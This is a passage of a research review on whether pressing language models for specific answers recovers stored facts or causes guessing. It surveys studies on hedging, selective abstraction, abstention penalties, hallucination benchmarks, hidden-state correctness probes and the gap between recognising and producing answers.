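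*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) tested for the same tendency in models' probabilities. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they know. Someone unsure where the cyclist Allan Peiper comes from might say "Australia" and leave out the region. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They replaced the names in sentence openings such as "Allan Peiper was born in" with invented ones, after checking on a sample that such names hardly ever appeared in the training text. They compared the probabilities of false specific endings with those of true general ones, such as "a region in his country".

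The larger models favoured the false specific endings, while the smaller models favoured the general ones. The preference for specific endings also grew when the models saw more text about the person before the gap. But Pythia models only continue text and have had no training as assistants. Writers rarely say that someone "was born in a region in his country", so a model that imitates text well will give that phrase a low probability whatever facts it has stored about the person. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining favours specific wording, but weak evidence about assistants that have learned to admit uncertainty.

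A specific wrong answer would be less harmful if its wording showed that it was a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one missing a key detail. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The share was higher for the complete questions, at about 78%, so the missing details don't explain the lack of hedging.

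The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but the difference is too small to be very useful. Given one wrong and one right answer, a reader who judged by hedging alone would pick out the wrong one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The study probably understates how often models express doubt, because its prompt asked for concise answers and the raters did not count words such as "likely" as hedges.

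These three studies suggest that models give coarse or hedged answers too rarely for eliminating them to bring large gains. Reducing abstention could still bring gains, because some models abstain often.

### Making uncertain answers coarser

If too much detail causes errors, one remedy is to let models be less specific instead of pressing them for more detail. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposes a method called selective abstraction for long answers. A model writes an answer, splits it into single claims and states its confidence in each. For each claim with confidence below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions, so "born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" and then "born in 1897". The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or deletes the claim if none does.

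To find out how much information this loses, the researchers measure how far a claim narrows down the possible subjects. The database Wikidata listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 came from London and 135,340 from England. The information in a claim is

1 − log(number who fit the claim) / log(number of people)

This gives 0.39 for "born in London" and 0.28 for "born in England". Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting the claim keeps none.

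They tested five models on biographies and on questions about a wider range of subjects. For each method, they plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information kept and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, selective abstraction reduced the area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for the other questions. The largest improvement was for GPT-5.2 on biographies, from 11.6 to 7.5 (on a scale where 100 is worst). For the much weaker gpt-oss-20b, the area fell only from 71 to 59, so vaguer wording does not fix a biography with many false claims.

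Simply telling the models to match their level of detail to their certainty worked less well. For the same amount of information, the share of unsupported claims was about 12 percentage points higher for biographies and 10 points higher for the other questions. Prompting for less detail is therefore a fairly crude tool, and prompting for more may be too.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, tested a similar method on 11,705 claims by GPT-5.4. The method raised the share of supported claims from 92.3% to 98.7% and kept 94% of the specificity, on a score that counts a coarser claim as 0.6 of a full one. Just deleting doubtful claims did almost as well, with 98.8% supported and 92% of the specificity kept. The reported totals imply that the method deleted 620 claims and made only about 260 coarser. The method checked claims against evidence, so the result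 does not show that a model can find its own weak claims from memory.

The trade-off in both studies fits the fabrication view, since removing a little detail removed a lot of errors. But a confidence threshold can also remove true details the model rated as doubtful, and some of those may be stored facts that pressure would bring out.

### Can recall and guessing rise together?

The retrieval view can accept the incentive argument and still predict that pressure helps, because the same pressure can increase both recall and guessing.

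The 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues allows a rough test of this. They gave four models the SimpleQA questions without mentioning the scoring, and then again with an instruction to make a best guess. In a third version, they told the models that abstaining would earn half a point, which gives the same incentive as a penalty of λ = 1. The table shows approximate percentages, and the net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

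| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct when told to guess | Net score | Net score when told the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 50 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 46 | 7 | 14 |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 abstained often, and only its accuracy rose much when it had to guess. If it followed the instruction every time, about 9 of every 33 abstentions became correct answers and the other 24 became errors. That success rate, more than one in four, is much higher than blind guessing would achieve on most of these questions, so the model had stored something useful about many of them. But the pressure also produced between two and three errors for each new correct answer. Both views were right about part of the result, and whether the extra correct answers are worth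 the extra errors depends on how much harm an error does.

Telling the models about a penalty improved the net scores of all four. They also abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores at λ = 3 and λ = 9, where all four would have done better by never answering. Mohamadi and colleagues found almost no response to stated penalties in 11 models. Even at λ = 100, those models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Their questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The two studies also tested different models, but one possible explanation for the different results is that developers have trained models to admit gaps in factual knowledge more than doubts about their reasoning.

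Penalizing wrong answers during training works better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles. With no penalty (λ = 0), it almost never abstained and got about 15% wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%. The model abstained on 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones, so it had learned to tell hard puzzles from easy ones. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything.

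On difficult mathematics problems, a larger model got 11.4% wrong when errors carried no penalty and 6.25% wrong when λ = 1. The share of correct answers fell only from 88.6% to 87.6%. With λ = 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of the problems. Puzzles and mathematics depend on reasoning, so these results don't prove that a penalty would teach a model to separate stored dates from invented ones. The researchers found a similar trade-off on medical questions, which depend more on recall.

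Another approach lets the model answer but also grades its stated confidence. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes such a method, from MIT researchers, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence (the Brier score). If the model's best guess at a date has a 0.3 chance of being right, reporting a confidence of 0.3 maximizes its average reward, at 0.09. Reporting 0.95 would give an average of about -0.33.

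In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the method reduced the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by up to 90% without reducing accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the mismatch worse. A confidence reward suits the retrieval view because the model can still give its best guess at an exact date, and the reader can see how uncertain that guess is. The benefit disappears if the product hides the confidence or the reader ignores it.

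### How often current models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tracks both correct and wrong answers with AA-Omniscience. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models gave only slightly more correct answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In the firm's later results, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy and a net score of 20, which implies about 37% wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 then reached 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, or about 24% wrong answers. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't have to come with more errors, although these models come from different companies and may differ in how much knowledge they store.

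In the current version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% correct. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second, but it guesses often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Since Astra's accuracy is below 79%, it must answer at least about 12% of all questions incorrectly.

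Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so a frontier model does not have to guess when it lacks an answer. But a low rate does not prove knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

The effect of pressure should therefore differ between models. When GPT-6.2 Astra fails a question, it usually gives a wrong answer already, so it has few abstentions that an instruction to guess could turn into correct answers. The same instruction could help Gemini 4 Carbon more if it abstains on facts it has stored, but it could also add more errors, because every failed guess would replace an abstention or a partly correct answer with a wrong one.

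## Do hidden states contain facts that the answers leave out?

Probing a model's hidden states is the most direct way to look for facts that it stores but leaves out of its answers. The most detailed study of factual questions found hidden knowledge in three small models, meaning that a probe ranked answers better than the output probabilities did. Later work suggests that some apparent hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. Even when a model's hidden states rank the right answer first, the model may never produce it.

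### How to build a probe for correctness

Researchers usually build a correctness probe in five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and pair them with both correct and incorrect answers.
2. Give the model a question followed by one of the answers, and record the hidden state at the last token in one layer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this is a list of 3,584 numbers.
3. Train the probe to give high scores to the states that go with correct answers and low scores to the others.
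4. Repeat this for other layers, and keep the layer that works best on a small set of extra questions.
5. Test the probe on questions it has not seen.

The most common probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training changes only the probe's weights and constant, not the language model. The usual test measure is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

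With thousands of weights, a probe might find patterns that have nothing to do with what the model learned. To check this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. All four reached an AUC of 1.0 on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers replaced the model's parameters with random numbers, the probes scored only 0.50 to 0.58, so the information came from the model's training.

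Early research tested single statements. In 2022, Burns and colleagues found a way to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions without labelled examples. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on labelled true and false statements. Orgad and colleagues (2024) studied answers that models had written themselves and reported that a model sometimes encodes the right answer while giving a wrong one. The early probes were fragile. Reviewing this work in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) note that accuracy fell by about 20% when other researchers negated the statements.

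Judging single statements also can't show that a model has stored an answer. A probe that rejects "May 19, 1958" as Mark Bils's birthday may have detected only that the model is unsure of the date. Detecting that uncertainty would help predict errors, but it wouldn't mean the model held a correct date that pressure could draw out.

### Comparing answers to the same question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing answers to a single question. They pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculate

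K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A K of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, which the study treats as full knowledge of the fact. Random scores give a K of about 0.5. If the model is unsure about the question, the scores of all the answers should fall together and the ranking should stay the same.

The researchers calculate K with four scoring methods. Three use only output probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model picks "correct" when asked to judge the answer. The fourth is a probe. A model has hidden knowledge if K is higher for the probe than for the best of the other three.

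The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions asking whom a person had married, which company made a product, which label represented a musician or who wrote a book. They wanted questions that were hard to guess and had one clear answer. They left out birthplaces because a city, a region and a country can all be correct. The study therefore tests whether models hold facts that their answers leave out, but not whether a model that gives "England" as a birthplace has also stored the town.

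For each question, each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones, and another language model graded them. In 64% of cases, the reference answer was not among them, so the researchers added it.

They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and sampled at a high temperature until it also gave a wrong answer to each one. The model tends to assign low probability to wrong answers that researchers invent, so a probe trained on those might learn to detect improbable text. With the model's ordinary answers, most of the right ones would come from familiar questions and most of the wrong ones from unfamiliar questions, so the probe might learn only to recognise familiar questions.

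The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher than the best output-based method's. For example, if that method ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gain would mean the probe ranked 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was better at judging its own answers when asked.

### The Volvo B58, ranked four ways

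For example, the table gives Gemma's scores for six possible answers to the question about the Volvo B58. The first two answers are correct.

| Answer | Probability | Adjusted for length | Prompted judgement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
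| BMW engines | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. By plain probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo" and lowers K to 2/8. When Gemma judges the answers, "Volvo Buses" rises to the top but ties with "BMW Group", and a tie doesn't count. Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones.

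The probe ranks both correct answers above the wrong ones, but its scores are low. It gives "Volvo Buses" 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would reject all six answers. "Volvo" only narrowly beats "BMW Group", 0.080 to 0.065. Both correct answers also repeat a word from the question, and a single example can't rule out that the probe learned to favour such answers.

### Right answers that never appear

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when it was added to the samples. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test that also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

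Luck explains very little of this. The study's counts imply that the models gave more than 200 different wrong answers to a typical question about a spouse, so a random ranking would put the right name first less than 1% of the time.

Another possible explanation is that the probe partly prefers names that look normal. It was trained on greedy answers for one class and high-temperature answers for the other. The added answers came from a database, while the wrong ones came from random sampling, which can produce odd or garbled names. Adding a wrong name from the same database to each list would test this explanation.

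Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the sampled answers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Choice of answer | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most probable whole answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
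| Perfect choice among sampled answers | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on average, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the most probable whole answer gave almost half that gain without a probe. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained only one percentage point.

A probe can have a high K and still pick wrong answers, because K measures how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. If a question has one correct answer and 200 wrong ones, and the correct answer ranks 21st, it ranks above 90% of the wrong answers, but the probe still picks a wrong one. The models produced at least one correct answer on 44.3% of the questions, and the probe picked a correct one on little more than half of those.

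The jump to 32.0% is the best evidence that useful knowledge goes unused, but no user could obtain that knowledge this way, because someone has to put the right answer on the list first.

### A model that always answers YES

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answers even when the information isn't confined to the model's hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, sets of premises, each with a possible conclusion, and asked it to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it did not. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as swapping which of two software components had been tested.

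The model answered YES to every question, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe of its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. By the usual reasoning, the model held information about which conclusions were valid that its answers did not reflect.

The researchers then looked at the last step before the answer. The model assigns one logit to YES and another to NO, and greedy decoding chooses YES whenever the margin, the YES logit minus the NO logit, is above zero. The margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. But every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even for invalid conclusions.

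The researchers made the model answer YES only when the margin was above about 2.9. They fitted this threshold on 29 logical structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating the process so that each of the 30 was the test case once. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin close to zero and raised accuracy to about 81%, while largely preserving the order in which the model ranked the conclusions. The prompt clearly brought out information the model already had, though it did so by giving examples rather than asking for more detail.

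Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations in which a model's answers are no better than chance. The last column adds what each situation implies for pressure toward specific answers.

| Situation | Output margin | Probe | Likely effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | Can help at once if it moves the threshold the right way |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Must change how the model uses its hidden states |
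| Undetected | Near chance | Near chance | Probably produces only guesses |

The small model was mostly miscalibrated, with some concealment, since the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. That gap shrank to 0.010 in a 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter one. If factual knowledge behaves the same way, probes may have little left to find in large models.

The third situation came up in a task where an ant moved on a grid and the model had to judge whether its stated final position was right. On short paths the margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. On long paths the figures were 0.54 and 0.58, so there was almost nothing to recover. The long-path result is reassuring about the method because it shows that a probe doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere.

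### Clues in the wording of an answer

Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, which is closer to how people use them. They compared probes with a simple classifier that used only ten visible features of each answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the simple classifier had an AUC of 0.95 under strict grading, compared with 0.82 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could spot without examining the hidden states.

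Grading errors made the probes look better than they were. When the researchers graded answers by matching keywords, the probe scored 0.86. But keyword matching partly measures an answer's wording, so a probe that detects wording will appear to detect correctness.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same problem when a probe chose among four sampled answers. The probe picked a correct answer in 34 of 39 groups, compared with 23 expected by chance, but a selector that used only visible features, such as length and whether the answer had a final line, succeeded in 35. In a second pool, where all the answers were complete, the probe was right in 27 of 32 groups and the simple selector in 24, a difference too small to be conclusive.

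Short factual answers contain fewer clues to whether they are correct. "Volvo" and "BMW" are both complete, and neither looks more correct. But names can still differ in length, spelling and overlap with the question, and *Inside-Out* compared its probe only with output probabilities. A classifier trained on visible features of the same answers would be an easy and valuable addition.

### How far logic results apply to facts

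Unlike a logic problem, which contains everything the model needs, a factual question requires the model to retrieve something from its parameters. Villuri and colleagues say that their results come from artificial tasks and may not hold for natural ones. Their threshold explanation also can't account for the whole gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the ranking, and therefore K, unchanged. Such a shift can explain why a model always answers YES, but not why it ranks "BMW" above "Volvo".

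*Inside-Out* also made a comparison much like the one Villuri and colleagues recommend. Its prompted judgement uses only the model's logits for "correct" and "incorrect", so it ranks answers exactly as their margin would. The probe still did better in every case. But the prompt used the letter A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and Villuri and colleagues found that using letters can make models' judgements much worse. With one arrangement of letters, a model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning it ranked almost every pair backwards. The judgements in *Inside-Out* weren't reversed, since they did better than the other two output-based methods, but asking for words instead of letters might have narrowed the gap with the probe.

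*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether trivia questions share the same signals as a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on the sentence task to predict the result of the model's check on its own answer scored 0.90 on wrong trivia answers, but a probe trained on wrong trivia answers scored only 0.57 on the sentence task. Probes for whether the model could correct its error did not carry over between the tasks. Detecting an error may therefore be a fairly general ability, while having the right answer available depends on the particular facts.

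A more direct test compares facts a model has seen with facts it has not. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, average probe scores were 80 and 83 out of 100 on two sets of facts from the training data, but 61 and 64 on two sets about later events. The probes were therefore detecting more than plausible wording.

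The study's most striking comparison is less convincing. For subjects that appeared exactly once in the training data, the same model's average probe score was 84%, while it answered 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The 30-point difference doesn't measure hidden knowledge, because the first number is an average score for correct answers and the second is a share of questions. In the 32-billion-parameter model, probe scores were lower for common subjects (72%) than for rare ones (84%), even though the model answered more questions correctly about common subjects (92%) than about rare ones (68%). For the later events in their main comparison, Ye and colleagues also kept only questions that all their models had failed, which may have exaggerated the contrast.

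### What only a model's own states reveal

Some information in a hidden state comes from the question itself. Most models struggle with a question about a little-known bassist, for example, so one model's states might predict whether another will fail. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's own states add to such predictions. They used probes to predict, before a model answered a question, whether its answer would be right. Some probes read that model's own states, and others read a different model's states for the same question.

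Across all questions, a model's own states had no consistent advantage. The researchers suspected this was because any two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so they looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own states were better in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions. The advantage did not appear in mathematics, which is another reason not to assume that results about logic apply to facts.

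The advantage of about 5% means that the probe on a model's own states closed about 5% of the gap between the best other model's AUC and a perfect score. When the researchers added a larger model to the comparison, the AUC gains for the three original models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. Gemma's result on TriviaQA implies an AUC of roughly 0.53 for its own states and 0.50 for the best other model's, so even the better probe was close to guessing. The gains were larger in the best layers, reaching 0.081 for Gemma on TriviaQA.

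Some of the advantage of a model's own states may also come from how the probes were trained and tested. Ashuach and colleagues trained them on all the questions, where signs that the other model will succeed usually help. They then tested them on questions where the two models disagree, where those signs always mislead.

Much of what the probes detected was familiarity with names. When the researchers reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance. A model may encode that it has seen a lot about Mark Bils without encoding his birthday. These results are good evidence that hidden states contain some private information about whether the model will succeed, but they don't show that the states contain the answer when the model fails.

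### Why probes fail on new tasks

If models had one general signal for truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. Azizian and colleagues tested this with seven sets of questions. Probes trained on any of the three sets of general factual questions worked fairly well on the other two, but not on biology or mathematics. Training a probe on every set except the one used to test it didn't solve the problem.

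Differences in the probes' weights are a likely reason for poor transfer. Two probes that detect the same pattern should have similar weights, but most pairs did not. Pairs with more similar weights transferred better, though similarity explained only about a third of the variation in transfer.

Other probes have failed more severely on data unlike their training data. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes of some early layers, trained on simple statements, almost always ranked false statements above true ones when the statements contained a negation. Probes of middle layers didn't have this problem. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained only on questions about common misconceptions had AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets.

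Training probes on several datasets at once often helps them transfer. *The Confidence Manifold* reports gains of 23 to 42 percentage points for the models with published results, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes of a 70-billion-parameter model work across many kinds of truth and lying if the training data covers all of them. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), in a later review, still describes transfer as difficult. These findings are consistent if models have some general signals of truth and many task-specific ones, and a probe trained on a single task relies mostly on the task-specific ones.

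Probes do better on ordinary facts. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple true and false statements and found that they also worked on trivia questions. The model's sampled answers to these questions were right 55% of the time. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of the accepted answers were right. Bao and colleagues also found that probes worked better on negation in more capable models, although they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success.

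*Inside-Out* trained and tested its probe on the same four kinds of question, so the probe may not work as well on questions about dates or places. But failure on dates would not prove that the model had stored none, since it might encode them in a pattern the probe wasn't trained to detect.

### Ranking an answer and supplying one

Choosing the right answer from a list requires much less information than producing it. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so identifying somebody's spouse among them takes about 33 bits, the equivalent of 33 yes/no questions. Picking the right name from a list of 200 takes fewer than eight bits. The wrong names in *Inside-Out* are plausible, which makes the choice harder than the bit count suggests, but a vague association may still be enough. A model that has stored only that someone's husband was a Hungarian composer could rank the right name first if no other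 Hungarian composer was on the list.

A perfect K can therefore mean that the model has stored the full fact, or only enough of it to reject the alternatives. Pressure might produce the right answer if the model has the full fact, but otherwise it will more likely produce a wrong one, such as the name of a better-known Hungarian composer.

Supplying part of the answer is a middle case, because the model still has to produce the rest. In the first-token experiment by Sok and colleagues, supplying the correct first token fixed about two-thirds of the errors when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but less than a third when it had ranked the token below the top thousand. So models can sometimes complete answers they would almost never start, but they are much more likely to succeed when they had already ranked the correct first token highly.

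This matters most for pressure through training, since a reward can directly strengthen only answers that the model samples. In *Inside-Out*, greedy decoding was right on 21% of the questions, and at least one of 1,000 samples was right on 44%. A reward could in principle strengthen the right answers in that 23-point gap, though some of them will have been lucky guesses and training normally draws far fewer than 1,000 samples. On a further 7% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first but the model never produced it. Something else, such as thinking or a different prompt, would first have to get the model to produce those answers.

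## Does recognising a right answer mean the model could have produced it?

Asking a model whether a given answer is right is easier than probing its hidden states. Models often judge answers better than they produce them, which is called the generator-verifier gap. For facts, the best evidence of this gap comes from a 2026 experiment that taught models invented facts. The models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. A model pressed for an exact answer at that stage will probably get it wrong. Training the model on its own judgements might work better, but only if it sometimes produces the right answer.

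### Checking a puzzle and checking a birthday

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three types of gap between recognising a right answer and producing one. A computational gap exists when checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as with a Sudoku. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognise great writing but can't produce it. A factual gap is the difference between answering "Is Paris the capital of France?" and answering "What is the capital of France?"

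We can learn little about the factual gap from evidence of a computational one. A completed Sudoku or a mathematical proof, like the logic problems discussed earlier, contains everything needed to check it, but nothing about the date "December 1, 1958" shows that it is Mark Bils's birthday. A model that has stored nothing about Bils can only guess, however long it reasons. If a model either remembers a fact or doesn't, checking a fact should be no easier than producing it, and there should be no factual gap. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from roughly this hypothesis.

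People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and they can often predict that they will. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Calderon and colleagues see a parallel in their reversed questions, which models answered much better when they were multiple choice. A vague association can be enough to pick a name from a list, and it may also be enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

### Asking a model to judge its own answer

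Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced the usual measure of recognition in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They gave a model a question and one of its own answers, such as "James Monroe" for the third US president, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. This measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The prompted judgement in *Inside-Out* works the same way.

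Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size (the largest model had 52 billion parameters). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers. Adding examples mainly made the probabilities match the real success rate and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. For short questions, showing the model five of its own answers before asking it to judge one of them also helped.

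Two of the study's other findings suggest that some tests make recognition look too easy. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models, and Kadavath and colleagues suspect that a model's own answers are hard for it to judge because it already rates them as plausible. Accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". A model can pick the best of four options by ranking them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to reject every other option.

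Later studies found that P(True) is still useful but easily distorted. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models before and after they were trained as assistants. After training, the average mismatch between P(True) and the real success rate rose from about 10 to 29 percentage points. The assistants also gave the same answer a P(True) about 16 points higher when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. Three of the four answers to each question were wrong, so most of this extra confidence went to false answers. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduces this overconfidence without retraining.

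Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two recent models to give a numerical probability that each of their own answers to 99 trivia questions was correct. The AUC was very good, at 0.92 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 5, but the models made only nine and eight errors, respectively. Rewording the request without changing its meaning moved the probability across a threshold of 0.8 for 4–9% of the answers.

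On harder questions, stated confidence can be much less informative. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked four models how confident they were in their multiple-choice answers, and later had them decide whether to give each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Its AUC for correctness was 0.51 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for the probabilities of the answers themselves. A reward based on stated confidence might therefore strengthen the answers a model already tends to commit to, whether or not they are right.

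### Teaching models a cure for an invented disease

Davidson and colleagues controlled how often a model had seen each fact, which none of these other studies did. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They then trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on only these statements, with no questions. After each pass through the sentences, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether a proposed cure was right. They asked for each judgement as both "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model couldn't do well by always agreeing.

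All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. At one stage, recognition was well above chance while production was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but in one small model, Phi-4 Mini, the gap persisted throughout training. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the training sentences, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

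The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost much of their ability to produce the invented facts. Recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the facts. A model can therefore stop giving an answer without losing every trace of it, which is encouraging for the retrieval view. If the same happens in commercial models, later training could leave them able to recognise many facts they can no longer produce.

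In a third test, the researchers rewrote the sentences to give each fact a new answer and trained the models on those. When asked, the models gave the new answer, but they judged both the new and the old answer to be correct, which Davidson and colleagues call a "multi-verse" state. The new sentences didn't state that the old answer was wrong, and real news often doesn't either. In this case the models' answers are better than their judgement, so training them on that judgement could bring back outdated facts.

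The recognition test may have been too easy, however. In the false statements Davidson and colleagues describe, a real disease such as malaria replaces the invented one. A model could pass by accepting any claim that paired two invented names it had seen in training and rejecting claims such as "Hoibalbali cures malaria", without knowing which invented cure went with which invented disease. This could also help explain why the models accepted both the old and the new answers. Swapping cures between the invented diseases would be a stricter test. The researchers chose real diseases because they thought a claim about an imaginary drug and an imaginary disease had no clear truth value, but the training sentences establish which cure goes with which disease, so the stricter test would also be fair.

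### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues explain their results with three regimes of data exposure:

1. With too little exposure, a model can neither recognise a fact nor produce it.
2. With more exposure, it can recognise the fact but often can't produce it.
3. With enough exposure, it can do both.

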